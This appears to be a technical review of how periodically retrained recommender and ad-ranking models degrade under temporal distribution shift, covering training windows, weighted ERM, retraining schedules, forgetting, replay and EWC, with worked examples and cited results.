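# Periodically retrained models under temporal distribution shift: why they degrade, and how far invariant learning and augmentation help

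## Why a model trained on past behaviour meets a different future

A recommender system chooses which products, films or posts to show a person, and an ad ranker chooses which advertisements to show. Both usually depend on a model trained on logs of who saw what and whether they clicked, watched or bought. The operator uses the model for the next hour or day, logs what visitors do, and updates it. Behaviour changes in the meantime because prices move, seasons change and new people arrive. *Temporal distribution shift* is a change over time in the joint distribution of inputs (what the model receives about the person, the item and the occasion) and labels (what the person then did), so the next period differs from the training data.

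Sales promotions show the problem most clearly. Chan, Zhang and colleagues (2023) at the Chinese e-commerce group Alibaba reported in *Capturing Conversion Rate Fluctuation during Sales Promotions* that their production model forecast about a third as many purchases as shoppers made during one large sale. Alibaba's shopping site Taobao held 33 promotions in 2022, which took up about half the year.

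### The deployment loop

*ELBO_TDS* (Zhu, Fu and colleagues, 2025), a paper on recommendation in e-commerce search, states the constraints that most production systems share. The operator trains the model on data from periods 1 to T, where a period might be a day, and then uses it to serve period T+1. Data from T+1 can enter training only once that period has ended, by which time the model is needed for T+2. The model's training data is therefore always at least one period behind the people it serves, however fast training runs.

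In practice the lag is often longer. A click can be labelled at once, but a purchase may follow it days later. Alibaba's system counts purchases up to three days after the click, so some people marked as non-buyers in yesterday's log will still buy. Chan and colleagues describe the resulting choice between using recent data with incomplete labels and waiting for complete labels, which means training on older data. Preparing data, training and deployment add further delay. In the click-prediction system of *X-split Argus* (2026), these steps leave one to two days between the latest training events and the predictions, which reduces accuracy somewhat.

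### Where the assumption of a stable world enters

Nearly all these models learn by *empirical risk minimisation* (ERM): training looks for the model *f* with the lowest average loss on the training examples,

$$\hat{R}(f)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ell\big(f(x_i),y_i\big),$$

where $x_i$ is the input, $y_i$ the label and $\ell$ a penalty for a bad prediction. For clicks and purchases the usual penalty is log loss, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to what actually happened.

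A low average on old examples is useful only if it predicts a low average on new ones. The standard justification assumes that all examples, old and new, are independent and identically distributed (i.i.d.), meaning that each is a separate draw from one fixed distribution. Then, with enough data and a model that is not too flexible, average past loss is a good estimate of expected future loss. Drop the "identically distributed" part and a gap opens between the two:

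$$R_{T+1}(f)-R_{\text{past}}(f)=\sum_{x,y}\big[P_{T+1}(x,y)-P_{\text{past}}(x,y)\big]\,\ell\big(f(x),y\big).$$

If the distributions match, the bracket is zero everywhere and so is the gap. If they differ, the gap can be large, and it does not depend on the number of examples *n*. Collecting a hundred times more old logs therefore gives a more precise estimate of the past loss but does not shrink the gap. The examples are not independent either, since one shopper's clicks in an evening are related, but that mostly reduces the effective number of examples. The largest training set used by Zhu and colleagues has 28 billion examples, and at that size sampling error is a minor problem compared with a shift in the distribution.

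### Three kinds of shift

The joint distribution factors as $P(x,y)=P(x)\,P(y\mid x)$, where $P(x)$ describes which situations occur and $P(y\mid x)$ describes what people do in them. *Inherit4Rec* (Zhang, Jiao and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the short-video company Kuaishou, uses this factorisation to sort the causes of change in recommendation data. New user populations, new items and new display rules can shift $P(x)$, while changes in users' interests and feedback habits can shift $P(y\mid x)$.

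*Covariate shift* is a change in $P(x)$ while $P(y\mid x)$ stays fixed. For example, suppose a shop advertises at universities and students become a larger share of its visitors. Students still buy as they always did, but a model trained on few students was probably never very accurate on them, so its overall accuracy falls.

*Concept drift* is a change in $P(y\mid x)$. For example, after a phone maker announces a new model, shoppers who would have bought the old one last week no longer buy it at the same price. The correct prediction has changed even though the recorded inputs are the same.

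*Label shift* uses the opposite factorisation, $P(y)\,P(x\mid y)$, and only $P(y)$ changes. Suppose payday lifts a shop's purchase rate from 2% to 4%, while the make-up of buyers and of non-buyers stays the same. By Bayes' rule, every shopper's odds of buying then rise by the same factor, about 2.04. The model's probabilities are now all too low, but it still ranks shoppers by likelihood of buying as well as before.

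Real shifts often combine more than one kind, as Holzinger and Colletti (2026) note in *Drift Happens*, a study of how different neural networks age. Chan and colleagues checked the label-shift condition between two Alibaba sales a month apart and judged that it held. One combination of user group and product category made up 0.38% of purchases in the earlier sale and 0.36% in the later one. Another rose from 0.047% to 0.058%, an increase of more than a fifth, so the condition is only approximate even between two similar events.

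The classification also depends on what the operator records. If the inputs include the discount, a sale is largely covariate shift. Many more examples have a large discount, but the model may already have learned how discounts affect purchases. If the operator doesn't record the discount, the same sale is concept drift, because identical recorded inputs now lead to more purchases.

### Ways of updating the model

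*Incremental fine-tuning* starts from the last model's weights and trains only on newly arrived data. Zhang and colleagues write this as $C_{t+1}=\mathcal{U}(C_t;\mathcal{B}_{t+1})$, where the checkpoint $C_t$ holds the weights and the state of the training algorithm, $\mathcal{B}_{t+1}$ is the new batch of data, and $\mathcal{U}$ is the update. The update does not use earlier batches, so what the model learned from them survives only to the extent that the weights retain it. Old behaviour can still reach the model as input. *An Industrial-Scale Sequential Recommender for LinkedIn Feed Ranking* (2026) describes incremental updates that compute the loss only on new interactions but feed in each member's full history.

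*Sliding-window training* uses only a fixed stretch of recent data. The window can be a number of days or a share of the log. One comparison method in *Provenance Guided Incremental Learning Under Evolving Concept Definitions* (2026), for example, uses the most recent 20% of training records. Windows can also be combined with fine-tuning, as in the *X-split Argus* system, which fine-tunes its deployed model every day on the latest three days of data.

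*Full retraining* means training again on all retained data, old and new. Holzinger and Colletti do this throughout, building a fresh model for each cutoff date from everything before it. The usual objection is cost. *GenPage* (2026), which describes a model that assembles the Netflix homepage, calls daily retraining from scratch "prohibitively expensive" at that scale. Netflix instead runs a large training pass over a broad historical window from time to time. Between passes, it updates the model daily on the latest day's data, mixed with a sample of older data to limit *forgetting*, the loss of accuracy on earlier data after training on later data. Snap, the company behind Snapchat, also updates existing models, which estimate how individual users respond to product changes. It does so each week, using newly finished experiments. *A Large Scale Heterogeneous Treatment Effect Estimation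 Framework and Its Applications* (2025) describes the alternative, regular rebuilding, as slow and liable to produce outdated models.

### Testing on the next period

*Next-period evaluation* copies the deployment loop by training a model on data up to period T and testing it on period T+1. Zhu and colleagues split a 13-day shopping log this way, training on the first eleven days, choosing settings on the twelfth and testing on the thirteenth. Holzinger and Colletti extend the idea to a grid with a row for each training cutoff and a column for each test period. Cells on the diagonal give accuracy on held-out examples from the latest training period, and cells for later periods show how the same model's accuracy changes as its training data get older.

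A random split sets aside a random sample of the examples for testing. Training and test data then contain the same mixture of days, so the test measures $R_{\text{past}}$ and the gap in the equation above vanishes by construction. A model can score well on such a test and fail the next day. In *Data Processing for Offline Evaluation in Recommender Systems*, Mancino, Di Fazio and colleagues (2026) coded 1,497 pairings of paper and dataset from 517 papers and found random splits of some kind in 57% of the pairings. Splits that hold out later interactions by proportion or date made up 12.3%, and only some of those apply a single cutoff date to all users, which the researchers judge closest to deployment. Random splits are defensible when the task is to fill in missing entries in a static table of users and items, but they provide little information about how a model will perform on future data.

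A popular compromise, the leave-one-out split, holds out each user's last interaction for testing. It preserves the order of events within each user's history but not across users, since one person's last click may come months before another's. The training data can therefore include what other people did after the test interaction. *SplitLight* (2026), a toolkit for auditing datasets, found such leakage in 89% of test targets in a leave-one-out split of the Diginetica shopping dataset. *Time to Split* (Gusak, Volodkevich and colleagues, 2025) found leave-one-out splits in 77.3% of 75 recent papers on recommenders that predict a user's next item.

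To test how much the choice of split distorts conclusions, Gusak and colleagues trained three kinds of model at roughly a hundred settings each, then compared how the results ranked under each split with how they ranked under the most realistic test they could build. On a scale where 1 means identical rankings, leave-one-out averaged 0.71, while a split that used a common cutoff date and took each user's last interaction after it as the target averaged 0.83. When they compared only the best version of each model, leave-one-out gave much the same ranking as the realistic test. Leave-one-out therefore seems to do more damage when tuning a model than when choosing between well-tuned ones. Outside recommendation, Rubachev, Kartashev and colleagues (2024), in *TabReD*, found that on eight industrial datasets methods ranked differently under time-based splits than under random ones, and that the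 lead of XGBoost, a widely used decision-tree method, shrank under time-based splits.

Choosing settings on the most recent data keeps the days most like the test period out of training. *Understanding the Limits of Deep Tabular Methods with Temporal Shift* (2025) found that splitting training and validation data by date generally gave worse models than splitting them at random, and examined the extra lag between training data and the test period as one of the causes. An operator can recover much of the loss by retraining the chosen model on everything up to T. When Gusak and colleagues did this on an Amazon beauty-products dataset, one ranking score rose from 0.022 to 0.040, although the retrained model had more data as well as more recent data.

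### AUC and GAUC

Most of the results on recommenders are reported as AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen positive example (a purchase, say) gets a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one. Random scoring gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1. Small differences matter, and *GenPage* points out that a rise from 0.91 to 0.92 cuts the share of wrongly ordered pairs from 9% to 8%, which a mature system seldom achieves with one change.

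GAUC computes AUC within groups, such as each user's own examples, and averages the results. The two metrics can differ widely. On KuaiRand-1K, a public log of 1,000 users, the ordinary ERM model of Zhu and colleagues predicted "likes" with an AUC of 0.905 and a GAUC of 0.509. A model can get a high AUC by distinguishing users who often like items from users who rarely do, but this doesn't help it rank the items in a single user's feed.

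Neither measure shows whether the predicted probabilities are accurate. For a fixed model, AUC depends only on the distributions of scores among positives and among negatives, and pure label shift changes neither. Alibaba's online AUC fell by as much as 10% during the same sale in which forecasts were a third of actual purchases, so something besides the overall purchase rate must have changed. Predictions can also become too low overall while AUC barely changes. When Chan and colleagues removed a correction for the changed purchase rate from their method, AUC went from 0.875 to 0.874 while the ratio of predicted to actual purchases dropped from 0.99 to 0.80. An advertising system that sets bids from these probabilities would bid too low.

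### A luxury item on promotion day

Zhu and colleagues illustrate temporal shift with an expensive luxury item that few people buy until a promotion brings heavy discounts. Put invented numbers on it: 1% of viewers buy on an ordinary day and 5% on promotion day, and the model has no input that marks the promotion. If the true rate is *q* and the model predicts *p*, its expected log loss exceeds that of a perfect forecast by

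$$q\ln\frac{q}{p}+(1-q)\ln\frac{1-q}{1-p}.$$

On promotion day the true rate is 5%, but the model still predicts 1%. This error, called lag, adds $0.05\ln 5+0.95\ln(0.95/0.99)$, or about 0.041 nats per viewer, to the log loss of a perfect forecast (a nat is the unit of log loss under natural logarithms). That night the operator refits the model to the day's data, so it predicts 5% after the promotion ends and the true rate returns to 1%. This error, called over-adaptation, adds about 0.025 nats. That is less than lag in absolute terms but more relative to the loss of a perfect forecast, which is about 0.199 nats on promotion day and 0.056 on an ordinary day. Lag raises that loss by 21% and over-adaptation raises it by 44%.

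Refitting completely to one day is the extreme case of incremental fine-tuning, and a few cautious training steps would land somewhere between 1% and 5%. The other regimes give different compromises. Suppose nine ordinary days precede the promotion, with equal traffic on each day:

| Data behind the next day's model | Predicted rate | Excess loss if the next day is ordinary | Excess loss if the promotion continues |
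|---|---|---|---|
| Nine ordinary days, no update | 1% | 0 | 0.041 |
| Promotion day only | 5% | 0.025 | 0 |
| Last three days | 2.3% | 0.005 | 0.012 |
| All ten days | 1.4% | 0.0006 | 0.028 |

A one-day event barely changes the predictions of a fully retrained model, which is right if the event is over but wrong if the discount turns out to be permanent. After ten days at the new price, the model would still predict only 3.1%, whereas the three-day window would have reached 5% after three days. On the day after a one-day promotion, the window makes a smaller error than the refitted model, but it repeats that error until the promotion day leaves the window. The best regime depends on how long the change lasts, which cannot be determined from the log on the night of the promotion.

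Chan and colleagues added a yes-or-no promotion input to a model at Alibaba, so that it could learn both rates and switch between them. AUC rose only from 0.793 to 0.801, and predicted purchases went from 47% to 48% of the actual number. Their tentative explanation is that continuous updating had made the model forget what earlier promotions looked like.

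## The case for frequent retraining on recent data

The most direct way to reduce lag is to retrain frequently on recent user behavior. The operator does not need to know what changed or why, because a price cut, a new group of visitors and a change of taste all affect the next day's log, and a model trained on that log adjusts to all of them at once. This assumes only that tomorrow will resemble today more than it resembles last month. The latest checkpoint is also often a hard baseline for other methods to beat on public benchmarks.

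### What a stale model loses

The click-prediction system *X-split Argus* provides an unusually clean measurement of how quickly a model degrades when its weights are frozen. Its developers froze one checkpoint's weights and tested it on single days that began zero to four days after its last training event. They kept the inputs current, so every prediction used the person's history up to that moment. They measured normalised entropy, which is log loss divided by the log loss of always predicting the average click rate. The frozen model's advantage over the production system shrank by about 0.05 percentage points a day.

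In the main offline comparison, the new design's advantage over the older model was 0.81%, so each day of delay loses about a sixteenth of that gain. The histories were up to date, so they cannot explain the decline. The model's learned relation between histories and clicks had become outdated, and perhaps also what it had learned about particular ads, since any ad launched after the checkpoint was new to it. The developers cite this decline as their reason for fine-tuning the model daily. The model did better still with no gap, and they suggest that more frequent updates could bring further gains.

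Leaving a model without updates for half a year can do far more harm than letting its inputs go a few days out of date. *Long-History User Transformers for Real-Time Ad Ranking* (Ovchinnikov, Smirnov et al., 2026) describes a system at the Russian internet company Yandex in which a large network summarises each user's long history in advance and a small one adds the latest events when an ad slot opens. The system's score is the reduction in the production ranker's log loss, relative to the number of clicks. The deployed configuration gained 11.7 points on desktop search ads. Summaries five days out of date lowered the score by 0.38 points, and a six-month-old model lowered it by 3.40.

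Ovchinnikov and colleagues conclude that regular retraining is much more important than frequent refreshing of the summaries. However, the retraining delay they tested was about 36 times as long as the summary delay. If both losses build up evenly, each day of delay in refreshing the summaries causes about four times as much loss as a day of delay in retraining. The loss from old summaries may also be small partly because the team deliberately gave the large network only events more than two days old during training. The result shows that a model loses a good part of its value after six months without retraining, but it doesn't establish which component an operator should refresh first.

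*Efficient Dataset Selection for Continual Adaptation of Generative Recommenders* (2026), a Spotify study, covers longer periods, using the music and podcast histories of about 10,000 users from 2015 to 2025. The researchers trained a model on everything before January 2022 and tested how well it predicted what people played next. Their main score, NDCG@50, is higher when the item the person played appears near the top of a list of 50. On test sets reaching one week, one month, one year and three years past the cutoff, the score was 97%, 92%, 88% and 69% of its initial value.

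They then updated the model every six months with none, 20%, 50% or all of the newly observed listening sequences. Updating on a random 20% was much better than not updating, and closed 38% of the gap between no updates and full updates after one year and 42% after three. Choosing the 20% more carefully raised those figures to 72% and 78%. The best method favoured sequences that would push the model's weights in the same direction as a sample from the latest month, and penalised near-duplicates. To choose the sequences, it has to run the model forwards and backwards over all the new data, so it reduces computation by less than 80%.

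In the same study, the researchers also trained on a random fifth of the pre-2022 sequences. Compared with training on all of them, this lowered the score by 15% over the following week but only 4% over the following year. The extra old data helped less as the test moved further from it, which fits the earlier argument that more old logs cannot close a gap caused by shift. But the six-monthly updates added new sequences to the existing training data, so they support including new data without showing that old data should be discarded. Keeping the old data also avoids much of the forgetting that training on new data alone can cause.

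Every two weeks, Taobao updates a language model that predicts short descriptions of products a shopper might want next. The team trains it on interactions from the past 14 days. The *RecGPT Technical Report* (2025) says that with this training, the share of shoppers whose next product category appeared among those derived from 30 predictions rose from 36.7% to 37.8%. The baseline model had no such training, so the gain combines the benefit of recent data with the benefit of any real shopping data. The team also filtered the interactions heavily before training. A second language model removed accidental clicks, traces of promotions and products unsuited to the current or coming season, and the team then capped the number of examples per category.

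### How long the training window should be

The amount of recent data used affects two kinds of error. In the luxury item example, suppose *m* people view the item each day, 5% of them buy it, and that rate rises by *d* each day. The operator estimates tomorrow's rate by averaging the last *w* days.

Yesterday's log is never quite tomorrow's. The newest day in the window is one day behind the target, the next is two days behind, and the oldest is *w* days behind. The average age is $(w+1)/2$ days, so the estimate is too low by $d(w+1)/2$. The estimate also has sampling noise. If a single viewer's outcome has variance $s^2$, the average over $mw$ viewers has variance $s^2/(mw)$. Expected squared error is the squared lag plus the variance:

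$$\text{error}(w)=\frac{d^2(w+1)^2}{4}+\frac{s^2}{mw}.$$

A longer window increases the first term and reduces the second. The table uses a drift of 0.2 percentage points a day (*d* = 0.002), 1,000 viewers a day, and a yes-or-no outcome with a 5% rate, which has a variance of $0.05\times0.95=0.0475$. Errors are in percentage points, and the last column is the square root of the sum of squares.

| Window | Error from drift | Error from sampling | Combined |
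|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 0.20 | 0.69 | 0.72 |
| 2 days | 0.30 | 0.49 | 0.57 |
| 3 days | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.56 |
| 5 days | 0.60 | 0.31 | 0.67 |
| 10 days | 1.10 | 0.22 | 1.12 |

Three days is best, narrowly ahead of two. (The match with the three-day window of *X-split Argus* is a coincidence, since these inputs are invented.) Setting the derivative to zero gives the general condition

$$w^2(w+1)=\frac{2s^2}{m\,d^2}.$$

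Faster drift shortens the best training window, and so does more data. For a product with more than about 4,750 viewers a day, training on the latest day alone gives the lowest error, while for one with 20 viewers a day the best window is ten days. A real recommender has to learn about both kinds of product at once, and no single window suits both. Even a large platform with billions of examples may have very few for most of its products.

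The same calculation shows that shortening the window makes the estimate noisier, while retraining sooner with a window of the same length does not. Each extra day of delay adds another *d* to the lag without reducing the noise. With the three-day window, an operator who retrains only once a week has a combined error of 0.56 points on the first day and 1.65 on the seventh. The best theoretical argument for frequent updates is that, as long as the drift continues, their only drawback is the cost of running them.

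### Weighting old data instead of cutting it off

A window gives every day inside it full weight and every day outside it none. Jeong, Johari and colleagues (2025), in *Optimal Empirical Risk Minimization under Temporal Distribution Shifts*, replace this cutoff with weighted ERM. They minimise

$$\sum_{k=1}^{K}\beta_k\,\hat R_{T+1-k}(f),$$

where $\hat R_t$ is the average loss on period *t* and the weights $\beta_k$ are non-negative and add up to one. The problem is then to derive the weights from the way the distribution moves.

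Their model of movement is random. Starting from a shared parent distribution, each period makes every small region of the data more or less common by a random factor $W^t$, and these factors may be correlated over time. This is meant for what remains after the operator has accounted for trends, seasons and known events. With equally large periods and plenty of data, the expected excess loss is proportional to

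$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\Big(W^{T+1}-\sum_{k}\beta_k W^{T+1-k}\Big)^2\Big]+r\sum_k\beta_k^2 .$$

The first term measures how badly the weighted past matches the next period. The second is sampling noise. The ratio *r* is large when each period has few examples and the shifts between periods are small. For equal weights over *w* periods, $\sum_k\beta_k^2$ is $1/w$, so the noise term behaves as it did in the window formula.

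Three familiar practices are special cases. If sampling noise dominates, pooling all the data is best. If shift dominates and each period's departure from normal simply fades over time, nearly all the non-uniform weight belongs on the latest period. If sampling noise is again negligible but part of each departure vanishes by the next period, the best weights decay exponentially with age. In this third case, averaging over several days helps even with unlimited data, because any one day may have been atypical, however precisely the operator measures it. The window formula assumes that drift never reverses, so it can lead a large platform to use only the latest day when averaging would be better.

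Jeong and colleagues choose the weights by finding which weighting of summary quantities from earlier periods, such as the averages of the inputs, would have best predicted those values in each later period. Alternatively, they mix uniform, latest-only and exponential weights and choose the mixture by cross-validation, meaning repeated tests on held-out data.

They tested the mixture on a benchmark of American high-school yearbook photographs, where models trained on pictures from before 1970 must predict gender in later ones. They took networks that other researchers had trained by eleven methods and refitted only the final stage, using the derived weights. Accuracy rose for ten of the eleven methods, by 0.2 to 5.6 points, with ordinary ERM rising from 80.9% to 84.0%. The reported comparison does not include a final stage refitted with equal weights, so some of the gain may come from the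 refitting rather than the weighting.

A second test involved forecasting next-day volatility for 15 stock indices with weekly updates. The derived weights beat both pooling and a window of the latest ten weeks, but only tied with ordinary exponential weighting, which the fitted weights closely resembled. An operator who already uses a well-tuned exponential decay would probably gain little from the more elaborate procedure, though the theory explains why exponential weighting works.

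### When an update is worth its cost

Every update uses computing time, and a new model also needs checking before release. Regol, Schwinn and colleagues (2025), in *When to retrain a machine learning model*, treat the schedule as a trade-off between these costs and the cost of errors. Over *T* periods, the operator wants to minimise

$$\alpha R+\sum_{t=1}^{T}e_t ,$$

where *R* is the number of retrainings and $e_t$ is the error rate in period *t* of whichever model is then in use. The ratio $\alpha$ is the price of one retraining divided by the cost of getting every prediction in a period wrong.

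They also prove that the best schedule has at most $T-\sqrt{\alpha/L}$ retrainings, where *T* is the number of periods, $\alpha$ is the penalty for each retraining, and *L* is the largest difference in error rate, on the same test data, between models from consecutive periods. With eight periods, *L* = 0.01 and $\alpha$ = 0.5, the limit is 0.93, so the operator should never retrain. For example, retraining in period 4 replaces a model that is four periods older, which lowers the error rate by at most 0.04 in each of the five periods left. These reductions add up to at most 0.2, less than half the penalty.

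The operator must decide whether to retrain without knowing the future errors. Regol and colleagues fit a small regression that forecasts any model's error in any later period from the dates of the model and the period, the gap between them, and a summary of how far the data have shifted. They retrain if doing so lowers the 95th percentile of the forecast total cost, a pessimistic estimate. Over a range of assumed costs, this method had the lowest average cost of the practical methods on six of seven datasets, though sometimes by a very small margin. On the seventh, a flight-delay dataset, an earlier cost-based method did slightly better.

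On electricity price data, the best retraining frequency depended heavily on the retraining cost $\alpha$. With perfect knowledge of future errors, the best schedule had no retrainings at $\alpha$ = 0.9 and an average of 5.6 at $\alpha$ = 0.1, where accuracy reached 83%. At the lower cost, the forecasting method retrained 2.5 times and reached 75%. More frequent updates would have improved accuracy enough to justify their cost. ADWIN, a common drift detector that signals when a statistical test finds a change, triggered about one retraining at either cost. Detectors of this kind don't take the retraining cost as an input, so they can't adjust to it.

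Rahman and Tabassum (2026), in *Modeling and Controlling Deployment Reliability under Temporal Distribution Shift*, compared schedules on 1.35 million loans, with the task of predicting default in each year from 2010 to 2018. They charged five units for retraining and one for recalibration, which adjusts the predicted probabilities but not the ranking. A model trained once on loans from before 2010 had an average AUC of 0.608. Retraining every year on the previous three years raised it to 0.661 at a cost of 45. A selective policy, which acted only when the data had shifted enough, reached 0.641 with one retraining and two recalibrations. It obtained about 62% of the improvement for a reported cost of 12. (Those three actions add up to only 7. The rest is apparently the initial training, for which the unchanging model paid nothing.)

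The policy may be less cost-effective than it appears, because Rahman and Tabassum chose its thresholds using the same nine years on which they report its results, information an operator in 2010 would not have had. They also assumed the prices, and their dataset is one of a kind. Their claim that selective updates make performance steadier from year to year rests on a small difference with widely overlapping confidence intervals. Their firmer finding is that annual retraining gave the best ranking, while yearly recalibration alone left AUC at 0.608. For a lender, one retraining a year may be expensive because each new model needs approval. *X-split Argus*, by contrast, describes daily fine-tuning as needing little computing compared with serving predictions, so frequent updates are clearly worthwhile in that setting.

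### What recent data cannot reveal

All these methods can learn about the next period only to the extent that it resembles earlier ones. In the window example, the estimate lags behind a steady rise whatever non-negative weights the operator chooses, because a weighted average of past rates cannot exceed the highest of them. Abrupt changes are harder to handle, since a one-day promotion like the luxury item's ends before any update can reflect it. Even a weekly pattern can cause errors, because on Monday a three-day window contains only Friday and the weekend. Frequent retraining works best when a change lasts for many update cycles.

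In *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026) constructed an extreme case with a small language model. They put a year from 2024 to 2027 in front of each of a set of ordinary multiple-choice questions. They first trained the model to imitate a mixture of three policies, each of which answered questions labelled up to a certain year and refused any with a later label. The cutoff was 2024 for 80% of the mixture, 2025 for 15% and 2026 for 5%. They then rewarded correct answers on 2025 questions, and later on 2026 questions, to simulate regular updates on the latest tasks.

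Each update raised accuracy on the newly trained year, but accuracy on 2027 questions stayed at zero throughout. After the first update, the model followed the 2025 policy 81% of the time, and after the second it followed the 2026 policy 96% of the time. The mathematical analysis suggests why the first update did not favour the longest-lasting policy. On 2025 questions, the 2025 and 2026 policies earn the same reward, and between equally rewarded policies the one that starts out more common grows faster.

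The researchers deliberately built in this failure and call the set-up artificial. All three policies refuse 2027 questions, so no change in the mixture could have produced an answer. The experiment shows that a model can improve on every new period it trains on without improving on the next, even when the underlying task never changes. It isn't evidence that recommenders behave this way or that such failures are common. The researchers suggest keeping signs of the date out of the model's inputs, though a shop that did so would also lose useful information about the seasons.

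## How fine-tuning on new data loses older signal, and the methods meant to keep it

To reduce the computation that frequent updates require, operators often train on new data alone. Each update then fits the model's weights to the latest day and can erase what the model learned from older logs. Much of what is lost is out of date, but some of it, such as how shoppers behave on Saturdays or what an occasional visitor likes, would have improved the next day's predictions.

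### Why older data loses its influence

Training computes a gradient, which gives the change in loss for a small change in each weight, and then moves the weights a small step in the direction that lowers the loss. In incremental fine-tuning, that loss covers only the new examples:

$$w\leftarrow w-\eta\,\nabla\hat R_{\text{new}}(w),$$

where $\eta$ sets the step size. Old examples appear nowhere in this formula. A step that makes today's predictions slightly better goes ahead even if it makes predictions on last month's data much worse.

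The speed of the loss is easiest to see with a single weight. Let $w^*_t$ be the value that fits day *t* best. If the loss near that value is roughly a parabola, each step closes a fixed fraction of the remaining gap. When that fraction is 1%, for example, 69 steps close half the gap. Write *a* for the fraction that a whole day's update closes:

$$w_t=(1-a)\,w_{t-1}+a\,w^*_t .$$

The previous weight came from the same formula a day earlier, and substituting repeatedly gives

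$$w_t=a\,w^*_t+a(1-a)\,w^*_{t-1}+a(1-a)^2\,w^*_{t-2}+\dots$$

Data *k* days older than the newest therefore carry a weight of $a(1-a)^k$. The last column below shows how many days of equally weighted data would give the same sampling noise.

| Gap closed per daily update (*a*) | Weight on the newest day | Weight on data seven days older | Equivalent equal average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 0.4% | 3 days |
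| 20% | 20% | 4.2% | 9 days |
| 10% | 10% | 4.8% | 19 days |
| 5% | 5% | 3.5% | 39 days |

At 50%, a weekly pattern is nearly gone by the time it recurs. Slower updates don't fix this, because they also keep more from the six days in between. No value of *a* gives the data from a week earlier a weight of more than 4.9%.

An input for the day of the week works better. If a weight affects predictions only on Saturdays, its gradient is zero on every other day, so it keeps its value until the next Saturday. In a neural network, this preserves only part of what the model learned about Saturdays, because later layers combine that weight's output with other signals, and those layers change daily. This may be why the promotion input at Alibaba helped so little.

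Some forgetting is desirable. Jeong and colleagues showed that exponential decay is the best weighting under certain kinds of drift. But in plain fine-tuning, *a* is a by-product of the step size, the number of steps and the amount of new data. It differs from weight to weight and isn't chosen to suit how long each pattern lasts.

### Small samples and absent users

One day's best-fitting value is also a noisy target. If a product has 20 viewers a day and a true purchase rate of 5%, nobody buys it on 36% of days. The best-fitting rate for such a day is zero, so an update with *a* = 0.5 halves the predicted rate. There is about a one in eight chance that two consecutive days both pass without a purchase, which cuts the predicted rate to a quarter even though demand has not changed.

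Cases like this are common in recommenders because they usually give each user and item its own set of weights, called an embedding. A user who stays away for a month generates no gradient, so their embedding doesn't change. But the item embeddings and shared layers keep changing, and the user's old embedding may no longer fit them.

In *Causal Incremental Graph Convolution for Recommender System Retraining*, Ding, Feng and colleagues (2021) tried to correct for this. After each update, they mixed each inactive user's representation with the updated representations of the active users who had been most similar to that user before the update. They did the same for items. They measured recall@20, the share of test interactions in which the right item appeared among the top 20. On reviews from the business directory Yelp, the correction raised recall by 5% for inactive users, from 0.472 to 0.496,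 and by 2% for all users. Inactive users still got clearly worse recommendations than the average user.

Training several times on a small batch of new data, as operators may be tempted to do, can also make predictions worse when the data are clicks. *Generalize for Future* (Zhu, Liu and colleagues) cites earlier evidence that one pass over sparse click data gives better predictions than several. A likely reason is that an embedding trained on only a few examples can memorise their outcomes, which doesn't help predict new ones.

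### KuaiRecV2 and the forgetting of Day 1

Li, Liu and colleagues (November 2026) measured how fast a large recommender forgets in *KuaiRecV2*. They released 30 days of logs from about 124,000 users of the video app Kuaishou, and trained a half-billion-parameter model on one day's data at a time to predict the next video a user would click. After each day's training, they also tested the model on clicks held out from Day 1. The score, hit rate at 50, is the share of cases where the clicked video ranked in the model's top 50.

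They also tried two standard remedies. *Replay* mixes stored older examples into training on new data, and here the store held 5% of earlier examples. *Elastic weight consolidation* (EWC) penalises changes to weights that mattered for earlier data.

| Trained through | New data only | With EWC | With 5% replay | Day 1 upload dates still eligible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Day 1 | 39.09 | 38.67 | 39.09 | 7 of 7 |
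| Day 2 | 17.89 | 22.93 | 25.24 | 6 of 7 |
| Day 4 | 1.03 | 1.13 | 5.59 | 4 of 7 |
| Day 7 | 0.19 | 0.20 | 3.20 | 1 of 7 |

The other hit rates in the paper are in thousandths, so 39.09 probably means 3.9% of clicked videos were in the top 50. Whatever the unit, the model had lost more than 99% of its score by Day 7. EWC helped mainly on Day 2 and made almost no difference by Day 7, while replay kept about 8% of the original score.

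However, forgetting Day 1 does not necessarily hurt a model on Day 8. The benchmark recommends only videos uploaded within the past seven days, which is the reason for the table's last column. By Day 8, every video eligible on Day 1 has left the pool, so a model that still ranked those videos highly would waste places in its top 50.

Expiry doesn't account for the whole decline. By Day 4 the score had fallen by 97%, but more than half of the upload dates were still eligible. Part of the drop could be displacement, because a model that has learned to rank newer uploads higher can push a Day 1 video out of the top 50 even if it retains information about what kind of video the user likes. Hit rate would also fall if the model had lost that information, so it can't be used to tell the two apart.

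In what appears to be a separate run, the model's hit rate on current data, measured on clicks held out from the latest training day, rose from 30.92 on Day 1 to 47.60 on Day 21 and was 41.83 on Day 30. Because the test clicks came from the same day as the latest training data, these results don't show how well the model would have served the following day. Li and colleagues compare the three training methods on Day 1 data only, so it is unclear whether replay would have improved the recommendations on Day 8.

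### Whether keeping older signal helps the next period

To test whether forgetting does harm, a researcher has to compare how models that kept different amounts of older signal perform on period T+1. Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2020) did this on two contrasting datasets in *How to Retrain Recommender System?* They split more than ten years of Yelp data into 40 periods of roughly three months, and three weeks of clicks on the news site Adressa into three periods a day. They argued that methods for protecting old tasks suit recommenders poorly, because a recommender only has to serve the next period.

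Ding and colleagues used the same two datasets and added Gowalla, a log of location check-ins. Their model also uses the network of links between users and items. *Incremental Learning for Personalized Recommender Systems* (Ouyang, Shi and colleagues, 2021) compared updating methods on job recommendations at LinkedIn and on a public log of display ads from Criteo. *Knowledge-Geometry Decoupling* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, August 2026) reported results for a search ranker at the online shopping company Shopee. The ranker was updated daily for 28 days and tested on each day's data before training on it.

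| Next-period test | Measure | New data only | Replay or weight penalty | Full retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp, simple model | Recall@20 | 0.353 | 0.375 (replay) | 0.414 |
| Yelp, network model | Recall@20 | 0.432 | 0.444 (EWC) | 0.525 |
| Gowalla, network model | Recall@20 | 0.386 | 0.394 (EWC) | 0.528 |
| LinkedIn jobs | Change in AUC | −4.4% | −0.1% (penalty) | Baseline |
| Criteo ads, seven-day mean | AUC | 0.715 | 0.717 (penalty) | 0.708 |
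| Adressa, simple model | Recall@20 | 0.378 | 0.365 (replay) | 0.163 |
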